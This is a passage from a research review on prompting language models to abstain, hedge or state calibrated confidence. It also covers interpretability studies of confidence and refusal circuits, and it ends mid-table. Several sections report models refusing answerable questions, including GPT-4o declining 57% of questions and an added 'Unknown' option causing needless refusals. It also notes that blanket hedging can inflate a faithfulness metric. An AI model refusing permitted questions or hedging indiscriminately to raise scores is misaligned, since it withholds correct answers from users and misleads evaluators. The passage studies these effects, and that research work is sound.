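Instructions may help more when they describe the questions a model should decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets that include questions with no definite answer. Some of these questions rest on a false premise, some leave out a necessary detail, and others ask about something nobody knows. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt that described such questions and encouraged the model to abstain from answering them.

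The prompt raised recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained, in both ordinary and reasoning models. It did not significantly lower precision, the share of abstentions that were on unanswerable questions. On HumbleBench, by contrast, false alarms grew faster than hits. If precision stays constant while recall rises, hits and false alarms have grown by the same factor, and d′ normally increases. For instance, if hits rise from 40% to 60% and false alarms from 5% to 7.5%, d′ rises from 1.39 to 1.69. A non-significant fall in precision is weaker evidence than constant precision, but it does suggest that the prompt did more than lower the threshold for abstaining.

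Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt repairs the models' reasoning about uncertainty, but it can work without doing so. When a question leaves out the dog's weight, a model that would otherwise have assumed a typical weight can notice the omission once the prompt tells it that missing information matters. The question about the composer's birthday is complete, so nothing in it shows the model that it lacks the knowledge to answer.

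## Asking a model to hedge or to state a percentage

When a model declines a question, the user loses any right answer it would have given. A model that hedges or states a percentage still answers, but shows how doubtful the answer is. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use a simulation to argue for this approach in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. Their simulated model gets 25% of questions wrong. Its confidence is well calibrated but only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71. To bring wrong answers down to 5% of all questions, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers. In published tests on factual questions, AUROCs are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, and even at 0.85 the model would have to withhold about 28% of its right answers.

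Hedging avoids this loss, but it helps only if the hedges fall on the doubtful answers.

### Scoring a hedge

Testers can compare a stated percentage directly with accuracy, but they have to turn a hedge into a number first. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced a way to do this that later studies adopted. The method gives each claim in a response two numbers between 0 and 1.

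Decisiveness is how likely a reader would think the claim is to be true, judging only from its wording, expressed as a probability. A second language model estimates it. "It was 9 April" scores close to 1, and "possibly 9 April, but I'm not sure" scores much lower.

Intrinsic confidence is a form of sampling agreement. The tester asks the model the same question twenty more times and calculates the share of new answers that don't contradict the claim.

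The faithfulness of a response is then

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

where the average runs over the claims in the response.

Suppose a model says Einstein's birthday is 14 March and the little-known composer's is 9 April. None of the twenty repeats contradicts the first answer, so the model's confidence in it is 1. Sixteen contradict the second, so the model's confidence in that answer is 0.2. The table shows how the wording affects faithfulness, assuming that "I think" has a decisiveness of 0.6 and "possibly" has a decisiveness of 0.2.

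| Wording | Einstein | Composer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stated flatly | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "I think" on both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "Possibly" on the composer only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Possibly" on Einstein only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Yona and colleagues use the conditional mean faithful generation score (cMFG), which sorts answers by intrinsic confidence into ten ranges of equal width, averages faithfulness within each range, and weights the ranges equally. A plain average over many questions would favour models that are usually sure of their answers, because unhedged statements match their confidence. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5 on cMFG, because its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence, and confidence averages 0.5 across the ten ranges.

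The 2024 paper and its 2026 successor treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose hedges are unrelated to its confidence. That is correct for a model that never hedges, but not for hedges in general. If every answer has the same decisiveness *d* and all ten ranges contain answers, then

cMFG = 1 − ½ × [d² + (1 − d)²]

| Decisiveness of every answer | cMFG |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 |
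| 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |

A model that hedges every answer to a decisiveness of 0.5 scores 0.75 on cMFG, although its hedges carry no information. Choosing each answer's decisiveness uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would give about 0.67. So a rise in cMFG from 0.5 to 0.7 can come entirely from less confident wording.

A simple check is to shuffle the model's decisiveness scores among its answers at random many times, recomputing cMFG each time. If the original cMFG is no higher than the shuffled values, the model's hedging is unrelated to which answers it is unsure of.

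### What asking for hedges changed

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models on PopQA and on a set of real user queries. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling the models to convey any uncertainty "by precisely hedging this answer" raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on PopQA but only to 0.59 on the user queries. Adding four worked examples raised GPT-4's score on PopQA from 0.58 to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's to 0.53. In two of the best-scoring cases, how decisively the model answered was only weakly correlated with its confidence.

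*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and 10 sets of questions, including mathematics and multiple choice. It also improved the method for rating decisiveness. On a sample of hedged answers, the new ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings, compared with 0.21 for the 2024 method, so the older scores are less trustworthy.

Without an instruction, the models wrote almost every answer decisively, even when repeated sampling showed great uncertainty. Their average cMFG scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Liu and colleagues then tried four short requests to express uncertainty, which raised cMFG by up to about 0.2. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 0.41 to 0.61, while GPT-4o mini gained only 0.07. These figures use the best-scoring request for each set of questions, so they somewhat overstate what a user would get by choosing one in advance. On average,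 the four requests scored about the same, but different ones worked best for different models.

Some of the starting scores are hard to interpret. Without an instruction, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.08 on one set of maths problems. A model that always sounds certain can score that low only if its answers don't cover all ten confidence ranges. Part of the rise from such a low score may therefore come from a change in which ranges contain answers.

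More elaborate prompts added little. Liu and colleagues tried twelve strategies, such as step-by-step instructions, worked examples, personas and a promised reward for matching words to confidence. The best raised a model's average score by up to 0.08, and none helped in every setting. Having one Qwen model revise its first answer lowered its score from 0.58 to 0.53.

Prompts based on metacognition, a person's awareness of their own thinking, did better. One kind told the model to reflect on its confidence before answering. Another described the model as an agent that is very good at sensing its own uncertainty. The most effective kind combined this description with examples of hedging language. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote twenty prompts of each kind, and the exact wording again made little difference. The table gives cMFG on PopQA for the prompts GPT-4o wrote, including a version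 with the hedging examples but no mention of metacognition.

| Model | Short request | Hedging examples only | Examples and metacognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

In three of the four models, at least two thirds of the gain remained without the metacognitive part, so the gain apparently came mostly from showing a model how to hedge.

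None of these scores exceeds the 0.75 that a model would get by hedging every answer halfway, so the gains don't establish that models hedged more on the answers they were less confident in. Other evidence suggests that, with the short requests, they mostly didn't. Liu and colleagues compared average decisiveness with average confidence across question sets and prompts, and found a clear positive correlation in only 2 of the 16 models. The metacognitive prompts may have improved where models hedged as well as how often, but cMFG alone can't separate the two effects. People preferred answers from the metacognitive prompts to those from a short request in 83% of comparisons, which is good evidence that the prompts improved the writing but weaker evidence about faithfulness.

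Nor do more recent figures settle the matter. In 2026, Yona and colleagues put the typical score of leading models at 0.5 to 0.7, without new measurements, and concluded that their wording is only weakly aligned with their confidence. Blanket hedging could produce any score in that range, so it is also compatible with no alignment at all. (A later section covers fine-tuning, which can train models to hedge faithfully.)

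### Faithful doubt can still miss errors

Model C from the first section was faithful even though it gave thirty wrong answers with complete confidence. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can remove them.

They argue that faithfulness is nevertheless a more realistic goal than eliminating errors. To hedge faithfully, a model only needs to detect its own uncertainty, whereas to avoid every error it would have to detect when its confidence is misplaced. This seems right in principle, but faithful hedges can separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as the underlying confidence does. The 2026 paper cites an average AUROC of 0.79 for one method based on repeated sampling, so even perfectly faithful hedges based on that measure could do no better.

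The paper also proposes reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors, so a suitably hedged wrong answer would no longer count as one. Under that definition, an instruction could reduce a model's hallucination rate just by adding hedges, without changing the answers themselves. Comparing rates before and after an instruction therefore requires the total number of wrong answers as well as the number that were wrong and unhedged.

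*MetaFaith* provides some evidence that faithfulness and ordinary calibration differ. Across question sets and prompts, faithfulness (cMFG) correlated weakly with calibration error (ECE) for most models, and for a few, such as GPT-4o mini, higher faithfulness went with a larger calibration error. However, Liu and colleagues calculated ECE from sampling agreement instead of from the hedges, so their comparison doesn't show whether an instruction that makes hedges more faithful also makes them a better guide to accuracy. A tester can check this by using decisiveness as the confidence score and calculating its AUROC against correctness, with and without the instruction.

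### General calls for humility

A general call for humility asks a model to consider that it may be wrong, and leaves more of the wording open than a request to hedge, which tells the model what to write. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested such a call on AI agents, which search the web and run code over many steps before answering. They chose tasks for which the underlying model, without tools, had given a wrong answer and stood by it, so the agent was likely to find evidence against its own belief during the task.

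The added instruction was to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, name "what disagrees with what", and state any remaining doubt in the final answer. The agent still had to give an answer. Sun and colleagues counted how many wrong answers included a specific doubt, such as two sources giving different dates, but didn't count a general "I'm not certain". The table shows results for four of the five agents on MoNaCo, a set of questions that require information from many documents.

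| Model behind the agent | Wrong answers with a specific doubt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% → 60.7% | 30.1% → 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% → 60.8% | 8.3% → 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% → 44.9% | 26.9% → 25.9% |
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 38.8% → 38.8% | 30.2% → 11.1% |

The instruction made three of these four agents express much more doubt, and all four became less accurate. Across three benchmarks and five agents, accuracy fell in 9 of the 15 combinations, rose in 5 and stayed the same in 1. Some combinations had only 11 to 13 tasks, too few for a single change in accuracy to mean much. On MoNaCo, which had over a hundred tasks per agent, all five agents became less accurate.

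The drop in accuracy probably has little to do with how agents handle conflicting evidence, because GPT-5's accuracy on MoNaCo also fell from 50% to 37% on comparison questions, where the model had started with the right answer or no firm belief. The extra instruction may have distracted the agents, or the added caveats may have made some right answers harder for the grader to recognise.

Sun and colleagues measured doubt only on wrong answers, so their study can't show whether it was well placed. An agent that mentioned a conflict in every answer would have scored 100%. The instruction also asked for almost exactly what the judge was checking for, so part of the increase may come from agents following a format.

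On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, the instruction did much less for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It raised the share of wrong final answers that mentioned a specific doubt from 0% to 3.9%, even though Claude had scored 90% on a measure of recognising conflicts or missing facts during the task.

Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, studied models that have only part of the evidence they need. Claude Sonnet answered 160 questions that each require three linked facts, using passages from a search system and between zero and three of those facts. Lathkar scored each answer's confidence from its wording, using hedges and specific names, and calculated an AUROC for how well that confidence identified the answers a better search system would have improved. A score above 0.5 is bad here because it means the model sounded surer of those answers than of the rest.

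The score was 0.613 with no facts supplied, 0.656 with one and 0.536 with all three. Lathkar attributes the rise to the model using a single confirmed fact as a starting point and confidently inventing the rest. The rise did not hold when Lathkar scored the same answers with a more detailed confidence measure, under which one fact lowered the result from 0.616 to 0.589.

The humility prompt told the model how many facts were missing and asked it to express uncertainty about whatever it couldn't verify. With one fact supplied, the score was 0.538, which Lathkar reports as a 0.118 reduction in confident fabrication. But the prompted answers came from GPT-4o, while the comparison score of 0.656 came from Claude Sonnet. In a separate test without the prompt, GPT-4o scored only 0.527 on three-fact questions. GPT-4o may have shown little misplaced confidence even without the prompt, so this is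 very weak evidence that the prompt worked.

In a second experiment, Lathkar asked GPT-4o to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, then scored both the ratings and the wording of the same answers. With one fact supplied, the ratings scored 0.684 and the wording 0.564. The ratings therefore carried more information, but they were higher on answers that needed improving, so trusting the highest-rated answers would have been worse than choosing at random.

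In theory, a tester could reverse such ratings, but only by knowing in advance which questions produce the reversal. Lathkar found no reversal in Claude Sonnet's answers to two-step questions that link one subject to another. Without labelled examples of the same kind of question, a user can't tell whether a rating of 5 makes an answer more or less likely to be right.

### Choosing a confidence scale

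Requests for a number usually specify a scale from 0 to 100. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested whether the choice of scale affects the answers. They used six large models and questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions.

On the usual 0-to-100 scale, each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of all its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers at 100, and 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave a rating of 95, and 85% of the answers with that rating were right. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers.

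Dai and Wang then changed only the scale in the request. Accuracy stayed about the same, but confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best on a scale from 0 to 20 and worst on one from 0 to 5. The pattern held in all six models and in a seventh, smaller one. With only six levels, a model probably has to give the same rating to different degrees of confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, the extra numbers may add little because models keep choosing familiar ones such as 90 and 95.

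Changing the confidence scale from 0–100 to 0–20 raised the M-ratio only slightly, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dai and Wang define both d′ and meta-d′ from the same confidence ratings and correctness labels, which makes their ratio a poor measure of self-knowledge, as the section on testing explained. Meta-d′ on its own also rose, from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.42 to 1.52 for Gemini. That supports a slight gain in discrimination, although comparing AUROC on both scales would be more convincing.

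Changing the ends of the scale didn't make models use it more evenly. When the lowest permitted rating was 60, their ratings still clustered near 100. With unusual limits such as 0 to 73, they still favored round numbers. A rating of 95 thus seems to be partly a default response, and its meaning depends little on where the scale starts.

The scale is therefore another part of the prompt to keep the same in both runs when testing an instruction.

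### Whether hedging words keep their meaning

A model might use "perhaps" differently from most people and still use it consistently. If its "perhaps" always went with about 90% sampling agreement, a user who knew this could translate it. (People also disagree with one another about what such words mean, which the section on reliance covers.)

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such consistency in 13 models across 11 sets of questions. They told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each hedge, they averaged the sampling agreement of the sentences containing it. If "probably" appeared in three sentences with agreement of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its value would be 0.8. They calculated a value for sentences without a hedge in the same way.

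Within one set of questions, these values worked fairly well. The average gap between a hedge's value and the model's confidence in new sentences containing it was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. When the values came from a different set of questions, the gap grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, the gap rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

The hedges' values were also close together. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, they typically varied by only about 8% of their average within a set of questions, although the model's confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1. Its choice between "possibly" and "probably" therefore revealed little about how sure it was. The narrow spread probably also explains why Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the smallest gaps between question sets, because when every hedge has nearly the same value, that value will fit almost as well on other sets.

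The order of the hedges looks more stable, in large part because the ranking includes unhedged sentences. In 11 of the 13 models, the ranking of expressions by confidence had an average correlation of at least 0.68 between question sets. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it stayed the same for one small Qwen model. For many models, then, whether a sentence contains a hedge is a more dependable signal than which hedge it contains.

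The same hedge also tended to go with higher confidence on question sets where the model was more accurate. In GPT-5, the correlation across sets between the confidence that went with a hedge and the model's accuracy averaged 0.63. "Probably" could therefore mean much higher confidence on an easy set than on a hard one. A table that translates a model's hedges into percentages would probably transfer poorly to other questions, as Moon's corrections did.

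## What the instruction changes inside the model

The evidence so far comes mostly from what models write. An instruction to admit ignorance could change that text in three ways. It could make the model's internal estimate of whether its answer is right more accurate. It could leave that estimate unchanged but raise the level of confidence required before the model answers. Or it could change only the wording, so that the model adds "I'm not certain" to answers while its internal estimate and the required confidence stay the same.

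A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes new activations. The instruction is part of the text the model processes, so it changes these activations whether or not it improves calibration. To interpret the change, researchers first have to find the activations that produce stated confidence and refusals. In steering, they add a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs and see how its output changes. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which words would be most likely if the model stopped there.

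### A confidence state just after the answer

In March 2026, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, which traced the source of a model's stated confidence. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the model's own earlier answer, then asked it to pick one of ten confidence labels. The model might compute its confidence only when it reaches this request, or earlier, while processing the answer. To distinguish the two, the researchers examined activations at the line break after the answer. Activations depend only on the text up to that point, so the later request could not have affected them.

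Steering at that line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token of the prompt also changed it, but only in later layers, and steering at the token right after the line break had no effect. The researchers then copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. This lowered the stated confidence, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two high-confidence questions had a much smaller effect.

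They also cut the last token's connections to earlier text. Cutting its connections to the question and answer made no more difference than a control cut. With a short prompt, cutting its connections to the line break changed the first token of the rating in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for the control. With a longer prompt, the same cut had no effect, possibly because the information also travelled through the many tokens in between. The line break is therefore an important source of stated confidence, but probably not the only one. The researchers found similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small.

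The line-break activations explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probability together explained 10%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's evaluation of its answer is richer than token probability. But these percentages measure how well each source predicts the model's stated confidence, not whether its answer is right. Token probability predicted correctness slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

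A request that comes after the answer can't alter the activations at the line break, only how the model turns them into words. An instruction at the start of the prompt could alter them, because the model processes it before the answer. Kumaran and colleagues put their request after the answer, so they didn't test whether an earlier instruction has this effect.

### Confidence and readiness to commit

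Even if stated confidence has a real internal source, that source may not be an estimate of correctness. Kumaran examined this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (June 2026). Four models without step-by-step reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Each model was later shown its answer again and decided whether to give it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". The earlier prompts didn't mention this decision.

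The table shows how well each reading predicted correctness and the later decision. The first row gives the range over eight combinations of model and question set, and the others give medians.

| | Stated confidence (labelled scale) | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| AUROC for the decision minus AUROC for correctness | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| AUROC for correctness, after removing what the two readings share | 0.49 | 0.69 |
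| AUROC for the decision, after removing what they share | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Stated confidence predicted whether the model later withheld its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. This alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. If a model withheld every answer it had rated below 70%, its ratings would predict its decisions perfectly, however poorly they predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability explained. The remainder still predicted the decision but predicted correctness no better than chance.

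Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate signal of readiness to commit to an answer. The part of stated confidence that token probability doesn't explain could also be ordinary error. If a model misjudges an answer and this affects both its confidence rating and its decision whether to commit, the error will predict the decision but be unrelated to correctness. On either explanation, this part of stated confidence didn't help identify wrong answers.

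In four reasoning models, stated confidence again predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations. But it also predicted correctness better than token probability did in 4 of the 7 combinations for which Kumaran had both measures. A reasoning model has usually reached its answer before it writes the final token, so that token's probability carries little information about earlier uncertainty.

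Kumaran then trained two probes on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer. One predicted whether the model would later decide to withhold the answer, with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen the question about withholding. The other predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of only 0.66. Some difference is expected because the model makes the decision itself, while correctness depends on facts it may not have. But the probes also relied on unrelated directions in the activations. The similarity between the two directions was −0.01, on a scale where 1 means identical, 0 means at right angles and −1 means opposite.

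Steering showed that the confidence state affects whether the model answers. Kumaran took the direction associated with stated confidence, removed the part it shared with token probability, and pushed Gemma 4's activations along the remainder. Pushing towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. An instruction that reduced readiness to commit in this way would make a model state lower confidence and decline to answer more often, without changing its information about which answers were right.

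### Accuracy and stated confidence in different directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a similar separation in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often the model would solve each question over 50 attempts, using prompts that asked only for a solution. They trained another to predict the confidence score the model would state, using prompts that asked only how confident it was of solving the question. Both probes worked, but in Qwen2.5-7B their directions had a similarity below 0.04 in every layer.

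Such a low similarity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because activations have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are almost at right angles. Two probes can also use different directions to predict related quantities. Miao and Ungar tried to rule this out by comparing sets of ten directions, which overlapped hardly more than random sets would. But when they used a simpler method, taking the difference between the average activations of high and low cases, the directions for confidence and accuracy had a similarity of up to 0.26, so the two may not be entirely separate.

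More surprisingly, when a prompt asked for confidence and a solution together, the similarity fell to as low as −0.63 with the simpler method. The activations associated with high stated confidence pointed away from those associated with accuracy. Miao and Ungar suggest that reasoning is responsible, because the model treats the effort of a hard problem as engagement with it and becomes more confident. The form of the request seems a likelier cause, because the prompt asked for the confidence rating first, and Miao and Ungar read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

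If so, changing a request can change how confidence and accuracy relate inside a model. That is relevant to any instruction, although neither of these prompts asked for humility. The figures also come from a base model, which has not yet been trained as a chatbot.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make its stated confidence too high. They took questions that two 3-billion-parameter chat models had answered wrongly, replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the right one, and measured how the swap changed the model's likelihood of giving a high confidence number rather than a low one. They focused on cases where the right answer made the model less confident, and traced the difference to particular components.

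Cutting 3,000 of the model's more than 500,000 internal connections removed 74% to 79% of its preference for high numbers. Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers, and largely the same ones appeared for three different sets of questions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this circuit responds to whatever answer the model has given, whether or not it is right. However, they traced the circuit only in cases where the truth had lowered confidence, which favours that conclusion. The evidence better supports the narrower finding that a small, stable part of these models pushes stated confidence upwards. An instruction could counteract that push and lower the numbers without using any information about which answers are wrong.

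### From confidence to refusal

A model might decline a question because its confidence is low or just because it has permission to decline. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, another study led by Kumaran, tested this. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no way to decline. It then answered them again with an option to abstain and a warning that it is "better to be safe than sorry". Token probabilities from the first run predicted which questions the model would decline in the second far better than the questions' difficulty or wording did.

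The refusals were nevertheless poorly chosen. GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, but its accuracy rose only from 64% on all the questions to 69% on those it answered. If its preferred answers had stayed the same, it would have withheld about 63% of its wrong answers and 53% of its right ones, a d′ of 0.26. The prompt may have worsened its choices by warning that some questions might have no correct option, when all of them had one. A model can evidently base its refusals on confidence and still withhold nearly as large a share of its right answers as of its wrong ones.

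The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B. Under the strongest push towards low confidence, it abstained on 66.5% of the questions and answered 59.2% of the rest correctly. Under the strongest push towards high confidence, it abstained on 7.0% and answered 53.7% of the rest correctly. By these figures, the additional abstentions removed about as many right answers as wrong ones.

This large change is weaker evidence about confidence than it seems, because the researchers built the steering pattern from the gap between the probability of the model's best answer and the probability of abstaining. Steering with a pattern that includes the tendency to abstain will almost inevitably change how often a model abstains. Kumaran's later experiment on Gemma 4 avoids this problem because its steering pattern came from ratings the model gave before it had any option to decline.

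In the final step, the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold. It declined more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first run affected its decisions about as strongly as the threshold did. But it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Given the same wording, Gemma 3 abstained too rarely, less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one that worked.

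Kumaran and colleagues infer that the stated threshold changes the model's rule for answering but leaves its underlying confidence essentially unchanged. The model's behaviour is consistent with this, but they measured that confidence in a run without the instruction. The probabilities they recorded with the instruction already reflected the choice to abstain, so they couldn't use them to check whether the underlying confidence had changed. The model's preferred answer did change on about a fifth of the questions.

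### The commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the point just before a model writes its first word. They took the model's score for its most likely way of starting an answer and subtracted its score for its most likely way of starting a refusal. The sign of the difference matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and many of the questions had no answer, for example because the supporting document was missing.

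The researchers gave each component of a model an adjustable gate and trained the gates to find which components affected the margin, typically about 5% of them. Components that favoured answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining. On many unanswerable questions, the later components reduced the push towards answering but didn't reverse it, so the model answered anyway.

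They then strengthened each group in turn. The error rates in the table are averages over the ten models. The d′ and c values are calculated from those averages, with abstention treated as the response, as in the section on testing.

| | Declined answerable questions | Answered unanswerable questions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model unchanged | 32.0% | 29.6% | 1.00 | −0.03 |
| Stronger push to answer | 21.0% | 41.8% | 1.01 | 0.30 |
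| Stronger push to abstain | 41.5% | 19.7% | 1.07 | −0.32 |

Strengthening either group of components moved the threshold but had little effect on discrimination, much as the cautious prompt did for questions about images. Switching off the components that favoured abstaining barely affected how well the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions, lowering its AUROC by 0.03, whereas switching off those that favoured answering lowered it by 0.17. The information about which questions have an answer therefore seems to lie mainly in the components that favour answering.

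A cautious instruction might work by strengthening the later push to abstain. That would explain why it often makes the model refuse more questions without making it much better at choosing which ones to refuse. But Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare instructions, and they didn't study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a wrong birthday for the composer.

### Refusals triggered by an extra option

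A prompt can also make a model decline to answer even if the prompt doesn't mention doubt or caution. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, revised 2026) used logic exercises that ask whether a conclusion is true or false. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite got 79% of them right on average. With "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 35% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points, even though every exercise had a definite answer.

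Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the share of refusals by at most 6.2 points. The researchers conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers the refusals, regardless of its wording. But the models may have guessed what the odd word was for, since "Cannot be determined" is the obvious third answer in a logic exercise. One model wrote that it couldn't determine the answer and would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

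When the researchers removed the option to decline and repeated the questions the models had declined, the models got about 66% right. Guessing would have given 50%, so the models had declined some questions they could answer. But a model that knew only a third of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 66%.

The models didn't choose at random which questions to decline. Without the option to decline, they did worse on those questions than on the full set, which implies that they would have got about 86% of the others right. On these averages, they withheld about 57% of their would-be wrong answers and 29% of their would-be right ones, for a J of roughly 0.28. The added option therefore also caused many needless refusals.

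On four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions, the "Unknown" option had little effect. Accuracy never fell by more than 4.2 points, and the models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time. Relabelling the true-or-false answers as A, B and C didn't remove the effect on those questions, so the label format doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps "Unknown" is a more natural reply to a question about whether a conclusion follows than to one that already offers four specific answers.

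The paper also claims that the models' later layers override correct answers. The first piece of evidence comes from a separate classifier that judged which answer the models' written reasoning supported. Adding an "Unknown" option raised the classifier's error rate only from 34.4% to 37.0%, while the models' accuracy fell by about 20 points. This suggests that the option changed the final answer more than the reasoning. But among the refusals, the classifier judged that the reasoning supported the correct answer in 40.6% of cases and a wrong one in 37.4%. This difference is small, and the classifier was wrong about a third of the time even without the extra option.

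The researchers also applied the logit lens to Olmo-3-7B, an open model outside the main test. When they added the "Unknown" option, its probability rose in the later layers, most of all in a version trained to follow instructions. They tracked only "Unknown", not the correct answer, so the result doesn't show that the model had the correct answer and then discarded it. Among the questions the model refused, the probability of "Unknown" also didn't distinguish those it could answer from those it got wrong without the option.

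Instruction training seems to be part of the reason models choose "Unknown". In the smaller Gemma 4 models, versions trained to follow instructions chose it much more often than base versions. The gap mostly closed in the two largest models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters. A test of an instruction that offers "I don't know" as a reply should therefore include a control run that offers the same reply without mentioning uncertainty. Otherwise, refusals caused by the extra option could be mistaken for an effect of telling the model to admit uncertainty.

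### The missing before-and-after test

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, a study of 30 open models, comes closest to directly testing an instruction's internal effect. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probability. Telling the models to make their stated confidence reflect their final-layer probabilities didn't significantly strengthen the correlation.

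These results suggest that tone can change the confidence a model states without bringing it closer to token probability. Even irrelevant text raised stated confidence. The correlation between stated confidence and token probability was already weak, at 0.135 on average, partly because many models gave nearly every answer a high rating. Criticizing a model is also different from asking it to be humble.

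*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training a model to state better-calibrated confidence left the overall structure of its activations nearly unchanged. Training a model to write a special marker of uncertainty during its reasoning changed the later layers much more. Stated confidence can therefore become much better calibrated without a large internal change, so a small change after an instruction wouldn't prove that the instruction had failed.

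No published experiment seems to have compared a correctness probe's readings with and without an instruction to be humble. The experiment would be fairly simple with an open model. Researchers would show the model a fixed set of its own answers under three prompts: one with the instruction, one with a neutral sentence of similar length, and one with neither. Under each prompt, they would train one probe to predict whether each answer is right and another to predict whether the model will stand by it.

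If the correctness probe ranked the same answers more accurately under the instruction than under the neutral sentence, the instruction would have changed the information inside the model. If only the second probe's output shifted towards withholding answers, the instruction would have changed the threshold for answering. If neither changed while the text became more doubtful, the instruction would probably have changed only the wording. The researchers would also need to steer the model along any direction that changed, since a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

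## How people act on a model's admissions of doubt

People see only a model's text, not any change an instruction makes inside the model, and they have to decide whether to act on an answer, check it or ignore it. Better-calibrated text therefore helps only if people respond to it sensibly.

Reliance is how far a person acts on a model's answers. It is appropriate when the person accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. A general fall in trust makes people reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Suppose three people each see the same 100 answers, 60 of them right.

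| Person | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions | Difference in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nearly everything | 54 of 60 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | 58 | 0 points |
| Trusts the model less in general | 36 of 60 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 52 | 0 points |
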